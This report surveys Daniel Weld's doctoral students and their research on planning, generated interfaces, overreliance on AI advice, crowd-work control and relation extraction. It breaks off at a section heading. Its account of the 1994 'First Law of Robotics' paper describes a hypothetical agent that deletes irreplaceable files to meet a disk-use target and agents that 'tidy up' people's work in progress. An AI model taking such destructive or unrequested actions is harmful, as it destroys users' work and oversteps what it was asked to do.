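# Daniel Weld's Doctoral Students and His Influence on Human-Centered AI Research

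## Who Weld's doctoral students are and what they studied

Daniel S. Weld is a computer scientist who spent most of his career at the University of Washington (UW) in Seattle, working first on automated planning and later on how people and AI systems share a task. In automated planning, a computer chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal or maximize expected value. Weld earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and biochemistry at Yale in 1982 and a doctorate at MIT in 1988, where his advisor was Tomás Lozano-Pérez, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. He began teaching at UW that year and remained a professor for nearly 34 years, according to Madrona, a venture capital firm where he has been a venture partner since 2001. He co-founded Netbot, which built a shopping search engine; AdRelevance, which monitored internet advertising; and Nimble Technology, a data integration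 firm. In March 2025 he was a professor emeritus at UW and the general manager and chief scientist of Semantic Scholar, a free search service for scientific papers at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), according to the University of Illinois iSchool's *Generative AI and the Future of Research Speaker Series* (2025).

Weld's first doctoral students mostly built planners, and as early as 1994 he wrote about the harm a capable planner could do to its user. Most of his recent students work on human-centered AI, in which researchers judge a system by how well it serves its users as well as by its accuracy.

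### The 1994 paper on harmful plans

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld wrote it with Oren Etzioni, his colleague at UW. They asked how to define harm formally, how a planner could avoid it without too much computation, what the planner should do when an order conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves. In one of their examples, a software agent ordered to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

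They proposed two kinds of constraint. The stricter one, *dont-disturb*, forbids the agent to make a given condition false at any point in its plan. Write $W_0$ for the state of the world at the start, $W_j$ for the state after step $j$, and $C\theta$ for the condition $C$ applied to particular objects, such as one particular file. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every step and every choice of objects,

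$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta.$$

In words, anything that met the condition at the start must keep meeting it. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed when it started, so no set of these constraints can be contradictory. The weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only to the final state, so the agent may uncompress a file to search it but should compress it again afterwards. In Weld and Etzioni's ranking, *dont-disturb* overrides the user's order, which overrides *restore*.

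Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each *dont-disturb* constraint. If it finds a possible violation, it has four options:

- **Disavow:** the effect already holds in the initial state, so the action does no new damage.
- **Confront:** the effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner makes that condition false first.
- **Evade:** the planner makes another part of the constraint true, so that the action no longer breaks it.
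- **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for another way to the goal.

Suppose the constraint protects every file without a copy on tape, and a possible step in the plan is to delete a paper. The file exists at the start and deletion is unconditional, so the planner can only evade the violation, by archiving the paper first, or refuse the deletion. The check is quick, and its time grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. But ruling out actions may make the search for a plan much longer, or even endless.

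All of this assumes an agent that knows the whole state of the world and is the only thing changing it. Weld and Etzioni called weakening those assumptions the most important open problem. They had least to offer on how an agent could protect people from their own actions. An agent that does not know what a person is trying to do may "tidy up" work in progress, and they guessed that users would find such vigilance "extremely annoying".

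The 1994 paper builds on UCPOP, a planner by Weld and his student J. Scott Penberthy, and its argument that cleaning up is usually easy relies on an analysis by Weld and another student, Anthony Barrett. Pynadath and Tambe also responded to the paper's challenge in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001). Weld's bibliography, *OLD technical publications by Daniel S. Weld*, lists the 1994 paper under intelligent user interfaces, not planning, but that isn't enough to conclude that his students' later research on people and AI grew out of it. Weld and Etzioni still write together. Their lighter piece, *The colorful and cranky language of the AI era* (2026), defines more than 35 phrases, from "AI slop" to "P(doom)".

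### "Intelligence augmentation"

In 1994 the planner checked its own actions against a definition of harm. In MIT CSAIL's *Intelligence Augmentation*, the abstract of a later talk on AI tools for scientists, Weld instead wanted people to do the checking and designers to make that possible. He expected AI tools to transform what everyone can do, especially knowledge workers, but only with better methods of interaction. He said ordinary interface design falls short because AI systems can behave differently from one run to the next, their behavior is hard to explain, and they make significant errors, including hallucinations, the false statements that large language models (LLMs) produce. He proposed "adaptive interfaces that let users control and verify their behavior".

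His test bed was Semantic Scholar, which recommends and summarizes papers and answers questions about them. Weld (2024) reported in *AI for Scientific Assessment* that it had 8 million monthly users and an index of 221 million papers.

These designs keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person supplies information, checks output or approves actions while an automated system works. Their weakness is that the person may not check the output, even when the interface makes checking possible. They may then accept an AI's suggestion when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Two of Weld's former students, Krzysztof Gajos and Gagan Bansal, have run experiments on overreliance.

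### Twenty-eight theses

Ai2 lists 25 people who completed doctorates with Weld between 1993 and 2022. University of Washington library records add three more, with Weld as the only named advisor: Lee (2023), who wrote *Human-AI Interaction for Exploratory Search & Recommender Systems*; Fok (2025), who wrote *Human-AI Mechanisms for Scholarly Knowledge Synthesis*; and Radensky (2025), who wrote *Mixed-Initiative Methods for Verifiable, Controllable Creation in Scientific Research*. Weld's *Mentoring* lists the same 28 people. The count varies slightly by source, since Weld's group, the university's Lab for Human-AI Interaction, also includes Quanze (Jim) Chen among its doctoral alumni.

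Half of the 28 students had a second advisor, often one whose field matched the thesis topic. Alon Halevy co-advised both theses on data integration, Luke Zettlemoyer co-advised one on extracting facts from text and one on training language models, and Jacob Wobbrock co-advised Gajos's thesis on interfaces. These students' research directions may therefore reflect their co-advisors' influence as well as Weld's.

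The titles give a fair picture of how the subjects changed:

| Years | Theses | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1997 | 5 | Planning (three theses), simulation, extracting data from web pages |
| 1999–2002 | 4 | Data integration, web personalization, programming by demonstration |
| 2007–2013 | 8 | Planning under uncertainty (three theses), personalized interfaces, the web, information extraction |
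| 2015 | 2 | Information extraction from text |
| 2016–2018 | 3 | Crowdsourcing |
| 2021–2025 | 6 | Human-AI interaction (five theses), language-model training |

Weld kept advising theses on planning in the same years that other students wrote theses on interfaces and the web. Planning theses by Mausam (who uses a single name), Peng Dai and Andrey Kolobov came out in 2007, 2011 and 2013, and all three earned honorable mentions for the dissertation award of ICAPS, the main planning conference. Weld's interest in users also started early. He lists a 1994 paper with Etzioni on a software agent as an interface to the internet.

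In 2010 Dai, Mausam and Weld put planning methods to a new use in "Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowdsourcing", which is about using a planner to manage tasks split among many online workers. Weld's bibliography lists the paper under planning, user interfaces and internet systems. The workers' answers vary in quality, and a planner built for uncertain outcomes can decide whether another answer is worth paying for. The next three theses after 2015 were all about crowds.

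The two 2025 theses come closest to the aim in Weld's talk. Fok built tools for reading research papers. One expands an abstract on request with passages from the full text, and another turns large sets of papers into tables, hierarchies and summaries. He kept the AI's output traceable to the source text so that readers could check it. His stated goal was a process that "enhances rather than replaces human judgment".

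Radensky studied the creative side of science. Her system Papers-to-Posts helps researchers turn a paper into a blog post. It shows them which parts of the paper the LLM included or left out, and lets them change the selection. Another system, Scideator, suggests research ideas by recombining elements of existing papers under the user's control. She concluded that scientists benefit more from AI suggestions when they can verify and steer them. According to Weld, Fok went to Microsoft and Radensky to Apple after graduating. Benjamin Lee, whose thesis applied human-AI interaction to cultural heritage collections, is an assistant professor at the University of Washington Information School.

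Some of Weld's recent work goes beyond assistance, however. According to dblp, a computer science bibliography, he and Radensky helped write "CodeScientist" (2025), a paper on "end-to-end semi-automated scientific discovery", in which AI does much more of the research than a reading tool does.

### Six students in particular

The rest of this report follows the research of six of Weld's 28 doctoral students. Gajos built SUPPLE, a system that generates interfaces to suit a person's device and abilities. Mausam, Christopher Lin and Jonathan Bragg applied planning and learning to crowd work, and Raphael Hoffmann trained programs to extract facts from text using cheap, noisy labels. Bansal studied teams of people and AI systems.

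| Student | Thesis | Co-advisor | Latest listed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mausam (2007) | *Stochastic Planning with Concurrent, Durative Actions* | None listed | Professor, Indian Institute of Technology Delhi |
| Krzysztof Gajos (2008) | *Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces* | Jacob Wobbrock | Professor, Harvard University |
| Raphael Hoffmann (2012) | *Interactive Learning of Relation Extractors with Weak Supervision* | Luke Zettlemoyer | Director of engineering, Google Research |
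| Christopher Lin (2017) | *The Intelligent Management of Crowd-Powered Machine Learning* | Mausam | Researcher, Microsoft/Semantic Machines |
| Jonathan Bragg (2018) | *Self-Improving Crowdsourcing* | Mausam | Senior research scientist, Ai2 |
| Gagan Bansal (2021) | *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* | None listed | Senior researcher, Microsoft Research |

The theses and co-advisors are from Ai2's list. Mausam's current job is from Weld's page, and the other five students' jobs are from the page of the University of Washington's Lab for Human-AI Interaction. Neither page is dated, so some of these people may have moved by the end of 2026. Bragg works at Ai2, where Weld ran Semantic Scholar, so his later work there may reflect working alongside Weld as much as having been his student.

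Four others belong in any account of the group:

- Tessa Lau (2001) wrote her thesis on programming by demonstration, in which a computer learns a procedure by watching a user carry it out, and later founded the company Dusty Robotics.
- Eytan Adar (2009) studied how the web and its use change over time and became a professor at the University of Michigan.
- Lydia Chilton (2016), now at Columbia University, designed ways for crowds to tackle open-ended problems, with James Landay as co-advisor.
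- Tongshuang (Sherry) Wu (2022) built interactive methods for finding and correcting the faults of AI models, with Jeff Heer as co-advisor, and joined the faculty at Carnegie Mellon University.

Mausam was Weld's student and, unusually, later co-advised four students with him: Dai, Kolobov, Lin and Bragg. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists 14 academic descendants for Mausam, the most of any of Weld's students, and 47 for Weld. Both figures are probably low, since the database includes only 19 of Weld's 28 students. Adding those 19 to all of their descendants gives 51, or 47 if the four students Weld shared with Mausam are counted only once.

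## Krzysztof Gajos: from generated interfaces to overreliance on AI advice

Krzysztof Gajos's doctoral project was SUPPLE, a program that builds a graphical interface for a particular person and device. Most software designers assume a user with steady hands, good eyesight and an ordinary mouse. In *Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces with Supple* (2010), Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock argued that people who don't match this assumption differ too much from one another for designers to serve each by hand. They wanted computers to generate interfaces for those people and human designers to keep serving everyone else.

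At Harvard, Gajos later turned to systems that give advice. His group has studied what causes overreliance and why people often learn so little even from good advice.

### How SUPPLE builds an interface

A programmer who uses SUPPLE writes a functional specification, a tree of the things a user must be able to see or control, instead of drawing a screen. In one of the paper's examples, the root of the tree is a classroom, one branch is a bank of lights, and each light has a power switch (on or off) and a brightness level (a whole number from 0 to 10). The programmer or the user can add constraints to the tree, such as a rule that all the lights must look alike.

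SUPPLE also needs a device model, which lists the available widgets (on-screen controls and containers such as sliders, menus and tabs) and limits such as screen size. Usage traces record which elements a person operates and in what order. They don't depend on a particular layout, so a person's habits on a desktop can shape the interface SUPPLE generates for a phone.

A cost function then scores each possible interface, and the lowest score wins. Write $R(e)$ for the widget that interface $R$ assigns to element $e$, and $T$ for the usage traces. The cost is

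$$\text{cost}(R,T)=\sum_{e}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k\,f_k\big(R(e),T\big).$$

Each $f_k$ measures one property of a widget, such as whether a number appears as a slider, and counts it more heavily if the person uses that widget often. The weight $u_k$ sets how much the property matters. The desktop version of SUPPLE has nearly 50 such properties, too many to weight reliably by hand. Gajos and colleagues therefore built ARNAULD, which shows a person pairs of interface fragments and calculates the weights from which fragment they prefer in each pair.

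The remaining problem is the number of combinations, which SUPPLE handles with branch-and-bound search, choosing widgets one element at a time. After each choice, it adds the cost so far to the lowest cost the remaining elements could have. If the sum is no lower than the cost of the best complete interface found so far, SUPPLE abandons every interface that starts with those choices. It also uses constraint propagation to rule out widgets elsewhere that no longer fit after each choice. Neither step can discard a better interface than the one SUPPLE returns, so the result is an exact optimum for the given cost function.

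In an invented example, the controls for two lights share a strip of screen 100 pixels wide. A slider is 60 pixels wide and takes 1 unit of effort per use, while a menu is 20 pixels wide and takes 2 units. The user operates light A nine times and light B once.

| Light A | Light B | Width in pixels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | Slider | 120 | Does not fit |
| Slider | Menu | 80 | 9 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 11 |
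| Menu | Slider | 80 | 9 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 19 |
| Menu | Menu | 40 | 9 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 20 |

The search starts by giving A a slider. Only 40 pixels are left, so constraint propagation removes the slider from B's options, and B gets a menu at a total cost of 11. The search then goes back and tries a menu for A. That menu costs 18 and B will add at least 1, which already exceeds 11, so the search drops both remaining combinations without completing either. If the user requires the lights to look alike, two sliders still don't fit, so the only solution is two menus at a cost of 20.

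In tests on real applications, SUPPLE chose from as many as $10^{17}$ possible interfaces. It found the best one in under a second in most cases and in a little over a minute at worst. Much of this speed came from constraint propagation. When Gajos and colleagues weakened it for the classroom interface, the search examined an average of 936 partial designs instead of 84.

This speed depends on SUPPLE being able to calculate a design's cost by adding up the costs of its elements. Some qualities of a design, such as the proportions of the whole window, can't be calculated that way, and on very large screens SUPPLE sometimes produced oddly tall or wide layouts.

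### The study with motor-impaired users

For people with motor impairments, Gajos and colleagues wrote a different cost function, which estimated how long a particular person would need to carry out typical tasks. Each person pointed, dragged, selected from lists and clicked repeatedly in a companion program, the AbilityModeler, which then fitted a model of that person's speed.

Searching with this measure is harder, because the time to move between two controls depends on where both end up. The team had SUPPLE assume the shortest possible distance and the largest possible target until it had fixed the layout. This cut the search time for one fairly simple interface from over five hours to 3.6 seconds. The slowest interface took 20.6 minutes, which is tolerable if the user's abilities change slowly and the computer can store the result.

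Eleven people with motor impairments and six able-bodied people took part in the study. The first group's conditions included cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, muscular dystrophy and spinal cord injury, and one participant worked a trackball with his chin. Each person used three dialog boxes: the font and print dialogs from Microsoft Word 2003 and one the researchers invented. Each dialog came in three versions. The baseline copied Microsoft's design or, for the invented dialog, followed a typical design. SUPPLE generated the other two, one from the person's stated preferences and one from their measured abilities.

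Participants with motor impairments were 28% faster with the ability-based versions than with the baselines, but only 10% faster with the preference-based ones. For able-bodied participants, the gains in speed were 18% and 4%. Across both groups, the share of operations with an error fell from 3.96% with the baselines to 0.93% with the ability-based versions. Participants with motor impairments rated the ability-based versions 6.00 out of 7 for ease of use, against 4.18 for the baselines, and found them less tiring. Their ratings of attractiveness did not differ significantly, but able-bodied participants thought the ability-based versions were much uglier.

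The designs differed from participant to participant. The man with the chin-operated trackball moved the pointer quickly but inaccurately, so SUPPLE gave him large targets and more scrolling. Another participant moved the mouse slowly but precisely, so SUPPLE put small targets in a single pane.

The generated dialogs had more screen space than the baselines, which may account for some of the gain in speed. An animated box also led participants from one control to the next, so the study hardly measured how long people take to find their way around an unfamiliar layout. It is still good evidence that the generated controls were physically easier to operate, at least in dialog boxes.

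### Generated interfaces in 2026

Researchers had been generating interfaces from abstract models since the 1980s. SUPPLE improved on this work by choosing the widgets, the layout and the division into windows or tabs in a single optimization. Gajos lists a 2019 Most Impactful Paper Award from ACM IUI, the conference on intelligent user interfaces, for SUPPLE.

Today LLMs write the code for whole interfaces on request. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026) describes this as a "stochastic continuation" of the older model-based tradition. It is stochastic in that the same request can produce a different screen each time, with no guarantee that any of them is the best. *DuetUI* (2025), which credits SUPPLE as pioneering work, says that problems with stability and consistency have kept LLM generators mainly in the hands of professionals. But LLMs offer much more freedom than earlier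 adaptive systems, which often switched among a finite set of predefined states, as *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) points out. An LLM can produce a complete new interface for each query.

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary users were making their own interfaces with chatbots by 2026. But a system still has to find out what a person wants, which is the problem ARNAULD was built to address. Kim and colleagues showed ten people interfaces made with Anthropic's Claude, and when prompted, the ten came up with 332 changes. Several said they would not have thought to ask for changes because the screens looked finished. The researchers propose building questions into the interface, for instance by showing a rough sketch first or offering alternatives. They cite Gajos and Weld for earlier ways of drawing out preferences from users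 of generated interfaces. Their tests were small, with 12 people in one study and three in another.

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) name ARNAULD among the systems that motivated their use of paired choices. They had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of generated screens. On average, two people agreed on the better screen only 62% of the time, so a single standard of quality would serve many users badly. Their method asks a new user for eight comparisons and predicts that person's taste from a weighted mix of the earlier judges. Twelve new users preferred the resulting interfaces to ones based on their own written preferences.

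### Making people think before they accept advice

In the SUPPLE study, people with motor impairments liked the designs that helped them most. When Gajos studied AI advice, he found less agreement between what people liked and what helped them.

Designers often explain an AI's suggestions in the hope that users will spot the bad ones. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. Gagan Bansal and colleagues also found in 2021 that explanations did not improve team accuracy. As a remedy, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt snap judgments. These steps make a person think before accepting advice.

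They tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise recommended replacing something else on the plate.

Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Each participant tried two designs.

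| Result | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but fell far short of eliminating it. When the AI was wrong, people who had not seen its suggestion did much better than those who had.

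Overall performance did not differ significantly between forcing and ordinary explanations. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those questions should have raised the total by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. The averages are noisy, but forcing may also have led people to turn down some good advice. If so, forcing becomes less worthwhile as the AI becomes more accurate.

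People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this trade-off is a correlation between how much participants trusted and liked a design and how poorly they did when the AI was wrong, but average trust and liking did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the ordinary ones.

The researchers also compared people by Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved on the easier step of finding the right ingredient. Forcing therefore gives the most help to people already inclined to think hard, which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos treated as an ethical problem with their own design.

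### Does AI help make people better or worse at the task?

In 2022 Gajos and Lena Mamykina found that AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decision-making, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. People who don't improve at a task will remain poor at catching the AI's mistakes. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), a study of when LLM assistants intervene in a person's reasoning, cites the 2022 paper as evidence that effort can improve long-term learning.

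Gajos's group then tried changing the explanations. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024; presented at the CHI conference in 2025) starts from the idea that people who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this and not what I had in mind?" The group's system predicts what a typical person would choose, compares it with the AI's choice and explains only the differences. An LLM puts the explanation into words.

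In an experiment with 628 people on recommending exercise, these explanations improved participants' unaided skill significantly more than ordinary ones did, without reducing accuracy. Having participants commit to an answer first, as a forcing function would, produced no more learning and left them feeling less competent and less autonomous. The benefit may not have come from predicting the person's mistake, since comparisons with a randomly chosen alternative did almost as well and the difference was only marginally significant. The experiment also measured only short-term learning.

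The group also tried varying the kind of help people received. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) treats each decision as a step in a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning under uncertainty. Before each decision, the system chooses among four kinds of help, including an explanation without a recommendation and advice only on request, based on the AI's confidence and the person's Need for Cognition. The researchers recorded 142 people receiving help chosen at random, then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward, to work out when to give each kind of help. One version rewarded accuracy on the task, and another rewarded how well people answered questions afterwards.

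The journal version, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, begins with research on adaptive interfaces, the field in which Gajos built SUPPLE. The system it describes picks help to suit a person's knowledge and motivation, much as SUPPLE picked widgets to suit a person's motor abilities and habits.

Training the system to improve accuracy worked more reliably than training it to improve learning. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those helped by the accuracy-trained system were more accurate than those who were always given the answer, and some human-AI teams outperformed both the people and the AI alone. The learning-trained system taught people more than the accuracy-trained one only in the first experiment, and only if they were low in Need for Cognition. In Harvard SEAS's 2026 account of the research, Gajos said that "we can optimize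 for human happiness", though these experiments optimized for accuracy and learning.

Other researchers have found both harm and benefit. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 engineers learned a new Python library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on comprehension and debugging and were not significantly more productive. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students with GPT-4 did much better on practice problems but 17% worse after losing access to it, probably because they had been copying answers.

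By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those with AI access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests, and the gain was still there a week later. The kind of task may explain the difference. Students can learn facts about a new subject from an AI's answers, but they miss the practice they need when it solves problems for them.

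The best-known evidence from working professionals is weak. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors' detection rate for adenomas, which are precancerous growths, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without AI. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after the introduction of AI differed in ways that affect detection, and detection of advanced growths did not decline significantly.

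*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do while help is available. In the study, 124 US adults recruited through the online platform Prolific solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when most of them could accept a small penalty for a hint that was always right. Afterwards, those who had asked for hints placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. However, people who struggle are more likely to ask for help, so the gap doesn't prove that the hints made people perform worse. In the randomized comparison, people offered low-penalty hints improved less than people offered none, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. After accounting for initial ability, the number of hints did not predict how much someone improved, but the time they spent working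 alone on the puzzles did.

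## Mausam, Hoffmann, Lin and Bragg: planning and learning with crowd workers

Dai, Mausam and Weld based their 2010 planner for crowd work on a model from research unrelated to crowds. That model is closely related to the Markov decision process, which Gajos's group used in 2024 to choose what kind of help to give a person.

### From Mausam's thesis to crowd work

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards or costs. The planner looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward. In the basic model, actions happen one at a time and each takes a single step. Mausam's thesis covers actions that take time and can overlap, as when a robot warms up a camera while driving. Overlap makes planning much harder, because ten actions that can all overlap give 1,023 combinations to consider instead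 of ten. Weld's bibliography lists several papers with Mausam on these problems, including one on concurrent actions in 2004 and one on actions of uncertain length in 2006.

In a Markov decision process, the planner always knows the current state. Someone who pays strangers to describe a photograph does not know how good the description is, and can only ask other strangers. The right model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state is hidden and each action produces an observation that gives some evidence about it. The planner works with a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, it computes a new belief $b'$ from the old belief $b$:

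$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts where the action has led, and the first factor gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely.

In *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows*, Dai, Mausam and Weld (2010) built a POMDP controller called TurKontrol. It runs a crowdsourcing workflow, which splits a large task into small steps that many online workers complete and check. In their example, one worker describes a picture, a second tries to improve the description, and others vote on which version is better. The hidden state is the quality of the two versions, $q$ and $q'$. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and an average diligent worker has a $1-q$ chance of improving a description of quality $q$.

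At each step the controller can pay for another vote, pay for another improvement, or submit the better version and collect the reward. A vote changes only the controller's estimates of the two versions' quality. It can raise the estimate for the old version as well as the new one, because a description that a good worker failed to improve was probably already good.

Workers' mistakes are not independent, because a hard question misleads many people at once. Dai and colleagues therefore gave each vote a difficulty $d$, which is highest when the two versions are equally good, and gave each worker an error parameter $\gamma$:

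$$d = 1-|q-q'|^{M}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+(1-d)^{\gamma}\right].$$

Here $M$ is a constant. When the versions are equally good, $d$ is 1 and every worker is right half the time. When the versions are very different, accuracy approaches 100%. Between these extremes, workers with a higher $\gamma$ make more mistakes.

All the 2010 results come from simulations. Dai and colleagues compared TurKontrol with a policy that used fixed numbers of improvements and votes, tuned to the workers' fees and accuracy. After subtracting workers' pay, TurKontrol's advantage peaked at 19.7% in the first test and reached 25% in a second test with less reliable voters. With very inaccurate workers, the fixed policy did about as well.

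A year later the same three tried the controller on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Dai, Mausam and Weld (2011) first estimated the model's parameters from workers' past votes and improvements. They then used TurKontrol and a fixed workflow to produce descriptions of 40 new pictures at the same cost, about 46 cents each. Other workers scored the quality of the descriptions, which averaged 0.67 with TurKontrol and 0.60 with the fixed workflow. Matching TurKontrol's quality with the fixed workflow cost 28.7% more.

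Much of the difference came from when TurKontrol bought votes. It bought none in the first two rounds, when almost anyone could improve the text, and more in later rounds, when a change was more likely to make it worse. The test covered only one kind of task, but it showed that the gain held with real workers.

### Why the controller has to look ahead

A controller can calculate how much another vote is worth. Suppose a yes/no label earns $1 if it is right, and each worker is independently right 75% of the time. The current belief in "yes" is 60%, so submitting now would be right 60% of the time. If the next worker votes "yes", the belief rises to 82%, but if the worker votes "no", it falls to 33% and the controller should switch its answer to "no". On average, the answer after the vote is right 75% of the time, which raises the expected earnings from 60 to 75 cents, so the vote is worth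 15 cents.

Now suppose the belief in "yes" is 80%. A single "no" lowers it only to 57%, so the answer is still "yes" whatever the worker says. One vote is worth nothing. Two successive "no" votes, however, would change the answer. The controller can therefore buy one vote and pay for a second only if the first is "no":

| Votes received | Probability | Belief in "yes" afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
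| Yes | 65% | 92% | Yes |
| No, then yes | 18.75% | 80% | Yes |
| No, then no | 16.25% | 31% | No |

This plan raises expected accuracy from 80% to 86.25%, a gain worth 6.25 cents. It uses 1.35 votes on average, so it is worthwhile if a vote costs less than about 4.6 cents. A controller that plans only one vote ahead would miss this gain and submit at once, even if votes cost a tenth of a cent.

TurKontrol therefore searches several decisions ahead. It finds the best sequence of a given length, takes the first action, then plans again. In the 2010 simulations, looking two steps ahead always beat looking one step ahead. Looking three or four steps ahead helped further when work was cheap, but each extra step multiplied computing time by about ten.

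### When to pay for a second label

Christopher Lin joined the project for its journal version, *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2013). He then studied the common case where people buy labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones. They can spend each dollar on a second opinion about an old example or a first label for a new one.

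Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) found in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* that the common practice of asking several workers about every example often wasted money. When they simulated workers who were right only 55% of the time, relabeling produced a better classifier on just 5 of 12 datasets.

Part of the explanation is how flexible the classifier is. Suppose it must learn that people over 65 are senior citizens. A classifier that can only draw a single cutoff will put it in about the right place despite some wrong labels, but one that can divide ages into any number of ranges will also learn the mistakes, so it needs cleaner labels. The budget matters too. In one simulation with 75% accurate workers, relabeling did better at first, but single labels overtook it at a budget of around 60,000 labels, because with that much data the classifier could learn the pattern despite the noise.

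In *Re-Active Learning*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) turned this into a choice the computer makes for each label. Standard active learning asks about the example the classifier is least sure of. If the program may also return to old examples, this rule can make it keep paying for the same answer, because an example near the classifier's boundary stays there no matter how many workers agree on its label.

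Their alternative, impact sampling, retrains the classifier as if each possible label had arrived, counts how many predictions change, and requests the label with the largest effect. But like the one-step controller, it assigns no value to a third vote after two workers agree, because that vote cannot change the majority. Lin and colleagues addressed this by calculating the effect of overturning the label and dividing it by the number of extra votes that would take.

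They tested the method on sentences that might or might not state where someone was born, using labels from real workers. For the same number of labels, the method trained a significantly better classifier than the standard methods did. On a set of galaxy images, the gain was not statistically significant. The method was also slow: choosing 1,000 labels for the birthplace task took over seven hours, or about 26 seconds each, roughly as long as a person would need to supply the label. It makes sense where labels are expensive and retraining is fast.

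### Hoffmann's training data from databases and readers

The birthplace task is an example of relation extraction, in which a program finds facts in text that link two named things. Hoffmann trained such programs by weak supervision, which replaces handmade labels with noisy ones that are easier to get. For instance, if a database records that Steve Jobs founded Apple, a program can treat sentences that mention both as examples of how people write about founding a company.

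Many of those sentences do not state the recorded fact. Earlier researchers had therefore assumed only that at least one sentence about each pair does. Their model also assumed that a pair has only one relation, though Jobs was both founder and chief executive of Apple. In *Knowledge-Based Weak Supervision for Information Extraction of Overlapping Relations*, Hoffmann, Zhang and colleagues (2011) found such overlaps in 18.3% of the facts from Freebase, a public database, that they matched to *New York Times* articles.

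Their system, MultiR, gives each sentence $i$ a hidden label $Z_i$, which is either one relation or "none". It accepts relation $r$ for a pair if any sentence about the pair has that label:

$$Y^r = 1 \iff Z_i = r \text{ for at least one sentence } i.$$

Two sentences about Jobs and Apple can therefore support two different facts. MultiR trains without anyone marking which sentence states which fact. It labels the sentences itself and compares the resulting facts with the database. If they differ, it finds the most likely sentence labels that would reproduce the database's facts and adjusts its weights toward them.

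MultiR recovered up to 25% of the database facts, compared with 20% for the earlier method, with little loss of precision. This comparison with Freebase probably understates MultiR's accuracy, because true facts missing from Freebase count as errors. Hoffmann and colleagues checked MultiR's ten highest-confidence "errors" and found that all ten were true.

Hoffmann's earlier work had involved people as volunteers. *Intelligence in Wikipedia* (Weld, Wu and colleagues, 2008) described a project to combine information extraction with editing by Wikipedia's users. *Amplifying Community Content Creation with Mixed-Initiative Information Extraction* (Hoffmann, Amershi and colleagues, 2009) presented a human-in-the-loop design that used each edit both to improve the article and to train the extractor. Readers who had come to an article for some other purpose saw facts the program had extracted and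 could confirm or correct them. This made readers significantly more likely to contribute, and their contributions significantly improved the extractor.

### Bragg's cheaper taxonomies and clearer instructions

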